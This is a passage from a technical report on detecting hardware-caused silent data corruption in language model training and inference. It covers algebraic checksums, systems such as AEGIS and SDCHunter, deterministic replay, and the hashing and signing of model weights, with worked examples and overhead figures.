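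This is weak evidence that silent corruption is rare in serving. All 156 incidents came with an error code, such as the one a server returns when it cannot complete a request. A replica that multiplied wrongly would normally return its answer with a success code, so it would probably not be in the data. Ranganathan and colleagues also left out less severe incidents, and a single replica that gave slightly worse answers would hardly have counted as severe.

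In the closest well-documented incident, ChatGPT began to produce nonsensical strings of words on 20 February 2024. OpenAI (2024) traced the problem to a software update, after which the programs that do the model's arithmetic gave incorrect results on certain GPU configurations. As a result, the model chose slightly wrong numbers when it picked its next token. The chips were working as designed, but a widespread arithmetic fault in hardware might have a similar effect. The problem came to light because the answers were nonsense.

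## How can checksums catch a wrong matrix multiplication?

Checking a matrix multiplication by repeating it doubles the computation. An algebraic checksum takes much less. Engineers compute a sum in two ways, once from the product and once from the two input matrices. If the sums disagree, something went wrong. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, traces the method to a 1984 paper by Huang and Abraham.

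### One sum, two routes

Let **1** be a column of ones. Multiplying a matrix by **1** adds up each of its rows. The order in which we group a chain of matrix multiplications does not affect the result, so

(*AB*)**1** = *A*(*B***1**).

The left side sums each row of the finished product. The right side sums each row of *B* and multiplies *A* by the resulting vector, without using the finished product.

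Suppose *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), whose sums are 41 and 93. Multiplying *A* by the row sums of *B*, which are 11 and 15, gives the same results, 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.

Suppose a faulty chip returns 58 instead of 50. The second row now adds up to 101, but the second entry of *A*(*B***1**) is still 93. Column sums can be checked the same way, because **1**ᵀ(*AB*) = (**1**ᵀ*A*)*B*.

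| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Row sum found | Row sum expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 58 | 101 | 93 |
| Column sum found | 62 | 80 | | |
| Column sum expected | 62 | 72 | | |

The wrong entry is where the bad row and the bad column cross, and subtracting the difference of 8 corrects it. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) describes a version that finds the column from row sums alone. It multiplies each entry by its column number before adding. The second row should then give 43 + 2 × 50 = 143, but it gives 159, 16 too many. Dividing 16 by the plain difference of 8 gives the column number, 2. This works only if the row contains a single error.

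Several errors can cancel. If the chip returned the rows (27, 14) and (35, 58), all four entries would be wrong by 8, yet every row and column sum would be correct. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi, 2026) constructs this pattern to show that plain sums can miss errors. A real fault is unlikely to produce it by chance, but Freivalds' algorithm protects against it by using a random vector in place of **1**. If each entry of the vector is 0 or 1 at random, the check misses this pattern only when both entries are equal, which happens half the time. Ten independent vectors would all miss it about once in 1,000 attempts.

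The check also cannot detect wrong inputs. If the 8 in *B* had turned into a 9 before the multiplication began, both routes would use the 9 and give the same result. For the same reason, a server that had loaded the wrong model could pass every check.

### What the check costs

Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about 2*n*³ operations, because the product has *n*² entries and each takes about *n* multiplications and *n* additions. The check takes about 4*n*² operations: *n*² additions to find the row sums of *B*, 2*n*² operations to multiply *A* by those sums, and *n*² additions to find the row sums of the product. This is about 2/*n* of the work of the multiplication, or about 0.05% for *n* = 4,096.

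Real overheads are much higher, because a GPU also spends time fetching numbers from memory and starting each small task. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) timed the random-vector version with ten vectors on chips from Apple, AMD and NVIDIA. Processing the vectors one at a time added 3–12% overhead even for matrices with *n* of 16,384 or more. For small matrices, the check took at least twice as long as the multiplication. Processing all ten vectors together was much faster.

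### The trouble with rounding

On a working chip, the two checksums match exactly for whole numbers but usually differ slightly for floating-point numbers because of rounding. The check therefore needs a threshold below which it ignores the difference. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes the check to miss more errors.

The textbook threshold depends on *ku*, where *k* is the number of products that go into each entry and *u* is the relative size of a rounding step. The proof behind it requires *ku* to be at most 0.01. For *k* = 4,096, Ma and colleagues calculate that *ku* is about 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic, 4 in the standard 16-bit format and 32 in bfloat16. The theory therefore gives no valid threshold for bfloat16, the format in which developers train most language models.

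Khosla instead measured the rounding differences in 20,000 multiplications of random 4,096 × 4,096 bfloat16 matrices on a healthy GPU, and extrapolated a threshold that should cause one false alarm per million multiplications. A typical entry of the product has a magnitude of about 21. Rounding alone typically makes the two sums for a row differ by about 1.5, but the threshold is about 13. It has to be that high because each multiplication involves 4,096 row comparisons, any of which can raise a false alarm.

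Khosla then flipped single bits in the finished products.

| Bit that flipped | Share detected |
|---|---|
| One of the four upper exponent bits | 83% |
| One of the four lower exponent bits | 69% |
| Sign bit | 78% |
| One of the four upper fraction bits | 5% |
| One of the three lower fraction bits | 0% |

The threshold of 13 largely determines which errors the checksum catches. Flipping the sign of an entry of 21 changes the row sum by 42, which is well above the threshold, but flipping the sign of an entry of 5 changes it by only 10, which is below it. A flip in the lower fraction bits changes an entry by about 3% at most, which is too little to distinguish from rounding error.

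The detection rate across both exponent groups was 76%, below the 90% target Khosla set before collecting data. Missing flips in the fraction bits probably matters less, since those flips made no noticeable difference to the loss in the training experiments described earlier. The percentages come from tests with random matrices on one GPU model, so they may not apply to a real language model.

The analysis also contained a mistake that other engineers could easily repeat. Some flips made the difference between the sums infinite or undefined, and the code counted these as passes because a "greater than" comparison returned false. In the worst case, the mistake hid 14% of the corrupted samples, which were the most badly corrupted ones.

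### A disappointing test on faulty machines

Ma and colleagues tried checksums on the 15 faulty machines from their training study. They added the check to every linear layer, in both the forward and backward passes, and used 32-bit arithmetic so that the textbook threshold would be valid. Only one machine set off the check frequently, and most of the others never set it off. The same check in bfloat16 raised false alarms on healthy machines.

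The researchers suggest three reasons for the poor result. First, the errors may have been too small compared with the threshold. On one machine, about 0.5% of the attention outputs had been wrong, some by a factor of 1,120, but the researchers estimate that even if all those errors fell in one row, its sum would change only about fivefold. A worst-case threshold could miss a change of that size, since Gao and colleagues put such thresholds at 10,000 to 100,000 times the actual rounding differences. Second, the extra work of checking may have kept the chips less busy, which made faults rarer. Third, the faults may have occurred outside matrix multiplication.

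The switch to 32-bit arithmetic is another possible reason. ByteDance's engineers found GPUs that failed in one number format and worked correctly in another, so some of the 15 machines may have made few errors in this test. Ma and colleagues do not report how many 32-bit multiplications went wrong, so it is hard to say how many errors the check missed. The result is stronger evidence against the textbook threshold than against checksums in general. Ma and colleagues concluded that recomputing results might be the only reliable method.

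### How AEGIS works

Lei and colleagues describe AEGIS, the ByteDance detector that found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours. During training, it uses checksums to pick out suspicious results and recomputes only those.

AEGIS first avoids most of the rounding by adding up the GPU's 32-bit running totals before the GPU rounds them to bfloat16 and writes out the result. According to Gao and colleagues, checking at this point can reveal errors about 1,000 times smaller than checking after the rounding.

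Lei and colleagues tested the difference by adding errors to randomly chosen entries. Their reference error was as large as the median difference between the two sums on healthy hardware. Sums of the 32-bit totals detected it 98% of the time, and sums of the rounded bfloat16 outputs never did. The bfloat16 sums needed errors about 10,000 times larger to reach a similar detection rate. In production, the engineers never located a real fault using bfloat16 sums.

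AEGIS also adjusts its threshold during training. Rounding differences grow and shrink with the numbers in the model, which change slowly, so recent differences are a good guide to what is normal. When a difference exceeds the threshold, AEGIS marks the result as suspicious and raises the threshold, for example by doubling it, so that a burst of rounding noise doesn't produce thousands of results to recheck. If nothing suspicious happens for a while, it lowers the threshold again. A real fault also raises the threshold, so AEGIS may miss smaller errors just afterward, but one confirmed error is enough to identify the faulty GPU.

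AEGIS then saves what it needs to repeat the suspicious part of the calculation. For most multiplications this is one row of the input and the matching row of the output, since the weights are already in memory. Large models are often split into stages on different GPUs, and each stage spends some time waiting for data from the others. AEGIS recomputes the output row during these gaps, or in a short slot at the end of the step, so it doesn't have to stop training. It compares the two results bit by bit and reports a fault only if they differ. Engineers can then remove the GPU and resume from an earlier checkpoint.

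The recomputation filters out false alarms, but it could also dismiss a real fault. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) notes that rerunning a calculation cannot expose an error that occurs identically every time, whereas an algebraic check can. If a faulty circuit repeats the same mistake, AEGIS's sums will disagree, but its bit-by-bit comparison will find a match. Lei and colleagues report that all the faults they saw came and went unpredictably, which may be partly because AEGIS confirms a fault only when two computations disagree.

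### A cheap check for attention

Attention needs its own check because it involves more than matrix multiplication. Its softmax step gives each piece of text a row of attention weights that add up to one. If *P* is the matrix of these weights and *V* holds the values that the model combines, the output is *O* = *PV*.

In the backward pass, training computes *dV*, the gradient for the values, from *dO*, the gradient for the output:

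*dV* = *P*ᵀ*dO*.

Adding up the columns on both sides gives

**1**ᵀ*dV* = **1**ᵀ*P*ᵀ*dO* = (*P***1**)ᵀ*dO* = **1**ᵀ*dO*.

The last step uses the fact that every row of *P* sums to one, so *P***1** = **1**. The column sums of *dV* and *dO* must therefore match, and comparing them takes only additions.

For example, let *P* have the rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), and let *dO* be the single column (8, 4). Then *dV* is (7, 5), and both columns add up to 12. If a fault turns the first 0.75 into 0.85, *dV* becomes (7.8, 5), which adds up to 12.8.

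The check can also catch errors outside this multiplication. To save memory, FlashAttention keeps only one summary number per row from the forward pass and uses it to rebuild *P* in the backward pass. If an error occurs in only one of the two passes, the rebuilt rows will usually no longer add up to one.

The check misses any error that leaves the row sums intact. If a fault corrupts the stored queries or keys, from which the model computes *P*, both passes use the same wrong inputs, and softmax still produces rows that add up to one. This gap is significant because corrupted queries and keys did the most persistent damage in the simulations in *TrainSDC*.

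### Fingerprints of repeated work

AEGIS's other method compares results that many training jobs already compute twice to save memory. On a healthy GPU with suitable settings, the two results should be identical bit for bit.

AEGIS reduces each result to a short fingerprint to avoid storing the whole thing. Each bit of the fingerprint records whether an odd or even number of the output values have a 1 in that position. Any single flipped bit changes the fingerprint, but two flips in the same position cancel. When the training software repeats a chain of operations, AEGIS fingerprints only the last operation's result, because an error anywhere in the chain normally changes it. The method needs no threshold and works for any repeated operation, including the normalization steps that the algebraic checks do not cover.

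Comparing fingerprints found 12 of the 18 incidents. The algebraic checks, together with the warnings they produced, found the other six. ByteDance ran the algebraic checks on only a sample of the calculations, and they covered fewer kinds of operation, so these counts don't directly compare how well the two methods detect errors.

### Results and overhead

Lei and colleagues also tested AEGIS on the eight faulty machines, only two of which the vendor's diagnostics caught. They ran a training job ten times on each machine. AEGIS detected faults on all eight, although no single method detected faults on all of them. At least two of the machines had first been found with AEGIS, so the test favoured it somewhat. With only eight machines, the result is also compatible with a true detection rate as low as 63%.

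In production, sampling kept the slowdown to 0.86%. Without sampling, the slowdown averaged about 1.6% with row sums alone and 2.35% with both row and column sums, which the software needs to fully check the weight gradients. The worst case was 2.6%. These tests used up to 1,024 GPUs, and the overhead should stay low in larger jobs because AEGIS needs little extra communication between GPUs.

The only fault AEGIS is known to have missed was in an operation outside the model's main layers. Adding a check for that operation would catch such faults.

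AEGIS can also warn about differences that it has not confirmed by recomputation. It compares each GPU's checksum difference for an operation with those of the GPUs doing the same operation on other examples. If one GPU's difference is vastly larger than the 90th percentile, for instance a million times larger, AEGIS issues a warning. It issued 21 of these warnings. Eleven came from GPUs with faults that the engineers could reproduce, and six from the single suspect GPU mentioned earlier. Three more came early in training, when unusual numbers are common, and the paper does not explain the last one.

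In one case, a software bug triggered the alarm by making the program write outside its assigned memory, which changed a result between the two computations. A mismatch alone therefore does not prove that the chip is defective, though an operator would want to know about such a bug too.

### Checking a model in use

Much of AEGIS would not work on a model that is answering users, because without a backward pass there are no repeated results to compare and no *dV* to sum. The ordinary checksum for matrix multiplication still works, but its computational overhead changes.

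When a model writes one token for one user, each layer multiplies its weights *W* by a single list *x*. This takes about 2*n*² operations, and adding up *W* would take another *n*², so the check is no longer cheap by comparison. However, the weights don't change between requests. The operator can compute the column sums **1**ᵀ*W* once, save them, and then check each output with

**1**ᵀ*y* = (**1**ᵀ*W*)*x*,

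which takes only about 3*n* operations. Napolean and colleagues found that saving such sums made their check 6.4 times as fast for a multiplication of this shape.

Sums saved while the weights are intact will no longer match if a weight later changes in memory, so the check can reveal a corrupted weight as well as bad arithmetic. It would still miss a change small enough to be lost in rounding. A hash of the weights would catch that change, but it would not check the arithmetic.

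Attention needs a check that works in the forward direction. Each row of *P* must still add up to one, and *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* measured a worst rounding error of only 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ for these sums in 32-bit arithmetic. The second multiplication can use the standard check, *O***1** = *P*(*V***1**). FlashAttention never writes out the whole of *P*, so engineers have to build the check into the attention program or the chip. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (2025) proposes a version for specialized hardware, and *FT-Transformer* (2025) proposes one for GPUs. The GPU version uses only row sums, because column sums would need eight times as much extra memory.

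*Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues, 2026) measured how much checksums slow inference, and left attention out for this reason. Checking the other multiplications slowed the model by 6–13%. The paper also tested an alternative that takes less computation and only checks whether an entry is too large to be possible. An entry of a product cannot exceed the length of its row of *A* times the length of its column of *B*, where length means the square root of the sum of squares. In the worked example, the second row of *A* has length 5 and the second column of *B* has length 10. The entry can be at most 50, so 58 must be wrong, but a faulty 40 would pass.

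The limit is tight in this example only because the column (6, 8) is twice the row (3, 4). With 4,096 unrelated numbers in each, the limit is about 64 times the size of a typical entry, which is still low enough to catch the enormous values produced by flips in the top exponent bits. In ordinary models, the limit test kept 99% of the checksum's detection ability and added less than 5% to the running time, and almost nothing in the larger models. In the router of a mixture-of-experts model it kept only 55%, because small errors there can send text to the wrong expert. The 99% result may also mean that the checksum's own threshold was loose. Both methods missed some faults that changed the model's text.

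Models that run on 8-bit whole numbers avoid the rounding problem, because whole-number sums agree exactly. Flipped weights barely affect these models, but arithmetic faults can still corrupt their output. The chip keeps its running totals in 32 bits, and a flip in a high bit can change a total by more than a billion. In a medical language model, Napolean and colleagues found that one such flip changed the text of 85% of the answers that would otherwise have been correct. Their check removed all the silent corruption they observed but reduced the model's output per second by 30%. Most of the slowdown comes from running the check as a separate program that has to read the matrices again. They report that a checksum inside the multiplication program slows the model very little, although it cannot locate several errors in one row.

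Operators could save time by checking less. Huang and colleagues suggest protecting only the layers that don't lengthen the list of numbers they receive, since layers that lengthen it tend to dampen errors. *ReaLM* (2025) avoids unnecessary recomputation by ignoring errors that the model can tolerate, but a tolerance based on average accuracy might let through an error that affects safety.

The timing of the second computation also matters more in inference than in training. A training job can undo a bad step a few seconds later by returning to a checkpoint. If an inference server waits for idle time to confirm an error, it may already have sent the answer, and an agent may already have acted on it. The operator must either delay every suspicious answer or accept that some corrections will come too late.

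The nearest deployed example is Gao and colleagues' software for Huawei's Ascend chips. They describe it as production software and report that it slows the multiplications it protects by about 12% on average, but they don't name a service that uses it. No operator appears to have reported running algebraic checksums on a language model that serves the public.

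## What does repeating a computation reveal, and what does it cost?

Repeating a computation tests the whole result, while a checksum tests only one property that a correct result must have. If two runs should return identical bits and don't, at least one of them went wrong. This method, called deterministic replay, works for any operation, including those that have no checksum. It needs no threshold, because even a one-bit difference indicates an error.

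If two runs of the same computation disagree, engineers can't tell from those runs alone which one is wrong. They can usually find out with a third run, because two of the three should agree, or by comparing the results with those from a machine they know is healthy. Majority voting fails if most of the runs contain the same error. Zheng and colleagues consider this unlikely at ByteDance, where defective GPUs are rare and fail independently.

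### Repeating on the same chip

A second run on the same chip exposes an error only if the chip doesn't make the same error again. If the chip rarely fails, the second run will almost certainly be correct, so the two results will differ. But a chip that always fails on certain inputs could return the same wrong answer twice, leaving the error undetected, unless its errors vary from one run to the next.

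Experiments can miss the possibility that a fault recurs when a computation is repeated. When Altenbernd and colleagues tested repeating suspicious training steps, they switched off their artificial fault for the second run. They acknowledge that a real fault could recur.

Repeating a computation on a second chip can reveal an error, unless the error comes from something both chips share. A design flaw could affect every chip of the same model, and a software bug could affect every run of the same program. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) point out that a program that always returned zeros would be deterministic. But some bugs make runs differ. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of two language models, hash checks mainly caught defective GPUs but also exposed programming errors that would have made copies of the model diverge.

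### Why healthy chips disagree

Healthy chips often return different bits because they add numbers in different orders and round after each addition. The order depends on the kernel, the small program that a GPU runs for one operation, and on how the software divides the work.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) explains this with a GPU that adds up rows of four numbers. With one row, the GPU splits the row between two processors to keep both busy, and computes (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). With four rows, it has enough work without splitting, so one processor adds each row from left to right. In bfloat16, the row 256, 1, 1, 1 adds up to 258 when split and 256 when added from left to right.

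In training, some kernels add numbers in whatever order the processors finish, so the same GPU can give different results from one run to the next. If a network card fails, the communication software may also choose a different route for averaging the gradients, which changes the order of those additions.

When Zheng and colleagues ran a training job on 64 healthy GPUs and then on 128, the losses differed by more than the change a faulty GPU had caused. This complicates reproducing a problem on a smaller cluster. Meta searches for faulty machines by repeating short training runs on smaller and smaller clusters. A NaN is easy to recognize at any scale, but Meta says the method's success with subtler gradient errors varies with the data and the cluster size.

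When a deployed model repeats a computation, the bits differ mainly because of other users' requests. The load on a server determines how many requests it processes together, and this batch size affects the order of additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports giving a large open model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The software always picked the most likely token, so every answer should have been the same, but there were 80 different ones. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers switched to kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers matched.

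### The price of identical bits

ByteDance's engineers made repeated training runs produce identical bits. They turned on every deterministic setting in their software, disabled speed-based kernel selection, and fixed the order in which GPUs exchange and add gradients. They also recorded the random choices, such as the order of the training examples, so that a replay could repeat them. Step time changed by less than 0.01%, and debugging took 70% less time.

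The overhead might be larger for other companies. Thinking Machines Lab notes that one common way to make the backward pass of attention deterministic takes 40% more arithmetic. But at least one company besides ByteDance has trained deterministically. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a job on tens of thousands of chips in which every operation was deterministic, so repeating any step gave exactly the same loss.

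The reported overhead of repeatable serving ranges from almost nothing to most of a server's capacity. Thinking Machines Lab's first version took 55 seconds for a job that normally took 26, and a better attention kernel cut this to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34%. Zhao and colleagues found that kernels of this type could cut the number of requests a server handles by up to 74%. However, *EigenAI* (2026) reports that answers took only about 1.8% longer, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead of generating tokens this way as negligible.

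Much of the difference probably comes from the effort put into the kernels. A kernel that always adds in the same order can't adapt to the batch, so it may leave part of the GPU idle when there are few requests or do unnecessary work when there are many. DeepSeek's engineers addressed this by writing two attention kernels that add in the same order but suit different loads. The mix of requests also matters. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a server was handling ten ordinary requests when an eleventh arrived that needed a reproducible answer. The whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the server's total output fell by 56%.

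Zhao and colleagues avoid most of the slow kernels by controlling the batch. Most fast kernels give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. Their system therefore processes each prompt separately, then pads every later batch to a fixed size with dummy entries. One generation step took 32.6 milliseconds, compared with 88.4 for the slower kernels and 19.4 with no attempt at determinism. *Detent* (2026) describes another way to keep the batch from affecting the choice of kernel, which, according to the paper's title, runs at "near-stock speed".

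A deterministic setting doesn't guarantee bit-identical results. Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang on healthy hardware. vLLM's mode passed every test with Llama 3.1 8B, but both systems failed some tests of every kind with Gemma 3 4B. When the researchers changed only the batch, between 65% and 86% of the results matched, depending on the system and the attention kernel. An operator who treated every mismatch as a hardware fault would have removed healthy GPUs. The team's own software produced matching results in all 5,488 comparisons, but so far it works only on a single GPU and is slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

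### How SDCHunter finds one GPU among thousands

SDCHunter, which Zheng and colleagues built for ByteDance, replays a training job to trace a problem to a particular GPU.

After a warning sign, such as a loss spike or an unexplained crash, the job reloads a recent checkpoint and repeats the steps that led to the problem. Normally, each group of GPUs with a full copy of the model works on different text. SDCHunter instead divides the groups into two matching halves and gives both halves the same text. With 1,000 groups, group 1 would do the same work as group 501, group 2 as group 502, and so on. If the hardware is healthy, each pair produces identical bits.

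Each group splits its model's layers into several stages that run on different GPUs. SDCHunter hashes the data passed from one stage to the next and compares the hash with the one from the matching group. For example, if the hashes from groups 7 and 507 match going into stage 4 but differ coming out, an error must have occurred in stage 4 in one of the groups. If the comparison doesn't show which one, SDCHunter runs a third copy on spare machines. The operator then removes the suspect group, and training resumes on the remaining machines within an hour.

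Hashing at these boundaries slows the job by about 3%. The duplication adds more overhead, because half of the cluster does no new work during the replay. But the replay takes fewer than 100 steps, or less than 17 minutes if a step takes ten seconds.

SDCHunter continues the search for the individual GPU outside the training job. It repeats the faulty step on the suspect group and on a healthy one, this time hashing the intermediate results layer by layer. The first result that differs points to the operation that went wrong, and the training software records which GPU performed it. Engineers confirm the fault by replaying the same work on that GPU many times, which takes less than an hour.

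Zheng and colleagues use the detailed comparison only on a small group because of its cost.

| Where the software computes hashes | Extra running time | What a mismatch identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Where GPUs exchange data | 4.3% | The GPU |
| After each layer | 36.6% | The GPU and, in part, the operation |
| After each kernel | 683.9% | The GPU, the operation and the wrong result |

At the time of the study, SDCHunter had handled 40 incidents and cut diagnosis time from days to under an hour. It saves the most on rare faults. For a fault that visibly disturbs the loss once in 10,000 steps, the team estimated that an older method based on repeated software tests would use as much computing as 2.9 complete training runs.

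ByteDance reports that SDCHunter detected 100% of its confirmed defective GPUs. That figure may overstate the detection rate, because any GPU it missed might never have been confirmed as defective. When the researchers deliberately altered values, SDCHunter caught 91% of the faults. A replay of fewer than 100 steps also seems unlikely to expose a GPU that fails once in 100 million attempts, unless each step contains a great many attempts.

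### Repeating only suspicious steps

SDCHunter runs only after a problem becomes visible, as do most of the methods that need less computation. In *Gemini*, Google described replaying computations to isolate errors, scanning idle machines for faults and keeping spare machines ready. Finding a faulty machine could still take many hours, and engineers then had to redo a large number of steps. By the time of *Gemini 2.5*, repeating suspicious steps immediately had cut the search to a few minutes.

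The repeats added only about 0.25% to the computing, while full duplication would have added 100%. Most of the repeats were false alarms, but they took so little computing that this hardly mattered.

A more serious weakness is that nothing triggers a repeat if the corrupted step looks normal. When Zheng and colleagues altered values in a training job, monitoring the loss caught 16% of the faults and monitoring the gradient norm caught 17%. Both methods took more than 100 steps on average to detect a fault. Repeating the latest step by then would not reveal the fault, because both runs would start from the same damaged weights and produce the same result. Google doesn't say which metrics it monitors, so its trigger may work better than these.

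Altenbernd and colleagues monitor how much the size of the weight updates changes from one step to the next, a signal that responds as soon as a bad gradient reaches the weights. This monitoring adds about 1% to the running time. *TrainSDC* also checks for errors that leave little trace by always recomputing the queries and keys in attention, and it repeats a whole step only when something looks wrong.

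### Shadow machines

Shadow machines repeat some of the work whether or not it looks suspicious. Ma and colleagues propose adding one extra group of machines to a training job. At each step, this shadow group selects one of the regular groups, processes the same text and compares their gradients. The comparison has to use the regular group's gradient before it is averaged with those of the other groups.

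In a job with 1,000 groups, one shadow group adds 0.1% to the computing. If it picks at random, it checks each regular group once every 1,000 steps on average. Let *N* be the number of groups and *f* the fraction of steps in which a faulty group computes a wrong gradient. The average wait before the shadow group catches the fault is then

*N*/*f* steps.

One of the machines that Ma and colleagues tested produced a wrong gradient at every step, so detecting it would take 1,000 steps on average, or about three hours at ten seconds a step. Detecting a machine that errs once in 100 steps would take 100,000 steps on average, or nearly 12 days. Ten shadow groups would cut that to just over a day and add 1% to the computation.

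Meta describes a similar design, in which shadow machines repeat training steps at random times. If the results differ, training stops, engineers investigate only the machines involved, and the job continues on replacements. Meta warns that this requires major changes to the training software, more data movement and extra machines. It lists the design among its strategies but gives no results for it.

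### Generating the first token twice

Huang and colleagues suggest that, during inference, a server could repeat only the computation of the answer's first token. As the model reads the prompt, it stores a summary of it, called the KV cache, in memory. The second attempt reuses this cache and processes only the last token of the prompt again. If the two attempts produce different tokens, the server discards the work and starts over.

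In fault-injection tests, this method caught 82.2% of the faults that had made answers worse, and it increased the time to the first token by 3.37%. The server compares the chosen tokens, not the numbers behind them, so the bits don't have to be identical. Tiny rounding differences matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely. The method suits settings where the model always picks the most likely token. If the software picks tokens at random, two healthy attempts can differ unless they use the same random numbers.

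Most of the faults the check missed had corrupted the KV cache, which both attempts read. A flipped weight could go undetected for the same reason. The 82.2% figure also applies only to single errors that affect just one of the attempts, and a defective chip could make the same mistake in both. The check does not cover the rest of the answer.

### Full duplication or a random sample

Running every computation twice doubles the computing required, and running it three times to correct errors by majority vote triples it. If full duplication found incidents only as often as ByteDance's AEGIS did, it would use 1.9 million extra GPU-hours per incident. AEGIS used about 17,000, partly because it compares results that training already computes twice. Full duplication would probably find more incidents, but it would have to find more than 100 times as many to match AEGIS's GPU-hours per incident.

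In serving, an operator could repeat a random sample of requests on a different replica. If the operator repeats a fraction *s* of them, the extra computing is also *s*, and the chance of catching at least one of *k* wrong answers is

1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ.

| Share of requests repeated | Chance of catching a single wrong answer | Wrong answers before a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 |
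| 10% | 10% | About 30 |
| 1% | 1% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | About 3,000 |

Repeating a sample of requests is much better at finding defective chips than at protecting individual users. Suppose a replica answers one request per second and a defective chip corrupts one answer in 1,000. If the operator repeats 1% of requests, it has a 95% chance of noticing the defect within three and a half days, far sooner than with a test every 60 days. But by then users have received about 300 wrong answers. The operator will miss an error that happens only once 99% of the time.

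A flipped weight should be easier to find, because it can affect every answer from the replica. Many answers will have the same text as before the flip, so the operator should compare the raw numbers behind each token. If the numbers always differ, repeating a random 1% of requests will reveal the problem after about 100 requests on average.

Comparing raw numbers works only if a correct repeat produces identical bits, and ensuring that can take more computing time than the repeats themselves. If deterministic kernels slow every request by 34%, repeating 1% of requests adds little by comparison. The operator may be able to avoid the slow kernels by recording how the server grouped its requests and repeating the sampled ones in batches of the same size. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that ordinary serving software returned identical bits when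 given identical inputs and run with the same GPU model, software versions, number format, kernels and number of GPUs sharing each layer. The operator only needs to save the original results, so the repeats can also wait until the servers are less busy.

Even full duplication can't detect a wrong file if every replica loaded the same one.

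## What does a hash of the weights prove, and what does it leave out?

An operator doesn't need to run the model to check whether every replica loaded the right file. The operator can hash the file on each server and compare the result with the hash of the file that the developers evaluated.

The most common hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) explains the usual construction. The software cuts the file into equal blocks, which are 64 bytes each for SHA-256. It scrambles the first block with a fixed starting value to get 256 bits, scrambles those with the second block, and continues to the end of the file. The last result is the hash. Each result feeds into the next, so flipping one bit anywhere in the file changes about half the bits of the hash.

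### Accidents and tampering

A much simpler checksum is enough to catch accidental corruption. The bytes 10, 20 and 30 add up to 60, and if a fault turns the 10 into an 11, the sum becomes 61. But an attacker who wants to change the 10 to 15 can also change the 20 to 15, which keeps the sum at 60. Better checksums have the same weakness. CRC-32, a widely used 32-bit checksum, misses random damage only about once in 4.3 billion cases, but an attacker can get past it every time by altering the model and then adjusting four other bytes to restore the old value.

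A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 has no known shortcut of this kind. Finding a second file that matches a given hash would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts. A dishonest developer would have an easier task because it could choose both files. It could prepare many versions of a safe model for the evaluation and many of an unsafe one for deployment, then look for a pair with the same hash. That would still take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or around ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second.

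### Hashing a large model in parts

SHA-256 processes blocks in order, so large files take a long time to hash. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, an older model with about 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds on a CPU. If each of those weights takes four bytes, a 100 GB model would need about seven minutes at that speed. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) also puts the time for 100 GB at several minutes.

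The usual remedy is to hash parts of the model in parallel. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard for this called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a manifest that lists every file in the model with its hash. The list normally includes the configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Including the tokenizer matters because someone could swap it to change the model's behaviour without changing any weights.

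According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, the documentation for the standard's software, users can split large files into 1 GB pieces and hash each piece separately. They can also exclude certain files, such as a README, from the hash. Anyone can change an excluded file without changing the hash, so a verifier needs to know which files the publisher excluded.

A hash tree goes further and combines the separate hashes into one. For a model in four pieces with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄, the software computes

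*h*₁₂ = *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂), *h*₃₄ = *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄), root = *H*(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄),

where *H* is the hash function. Someone who trusts the root can check the third piece without having the other three. They hash it, combine the result with *h*₄ and then with *h*₁₂, and see whether they get the root. For 1,000 pieces, this takes ten other hashes. If fine-tuning changes one piece, the developer has to recompute only the hashes between that piece and the root.

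For most models, a plain list of hashes works nearly as well as the tree. A thousand SHA-256 hashes take up only 32 kilobytes, and a verifier can check any piece of the model against its own hash. The tree is more useful when a program needs a single value for the whole model but often has to recheck parts of it.

### Who vouches for the hash?

If an attacker can replace both the model file and the published hash, the hashes will still match. A digital signature prevents this. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker without the private key can't produce a valid signature for a different manifest.

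The verifier still has to know whose signature to expect, because an impostor can sign a model too, though only under its own identity. On OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, describes several uploads of Meta's Llama models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The publishers included Meta and security researchers who were showing that a familiar name does not make a model safe.

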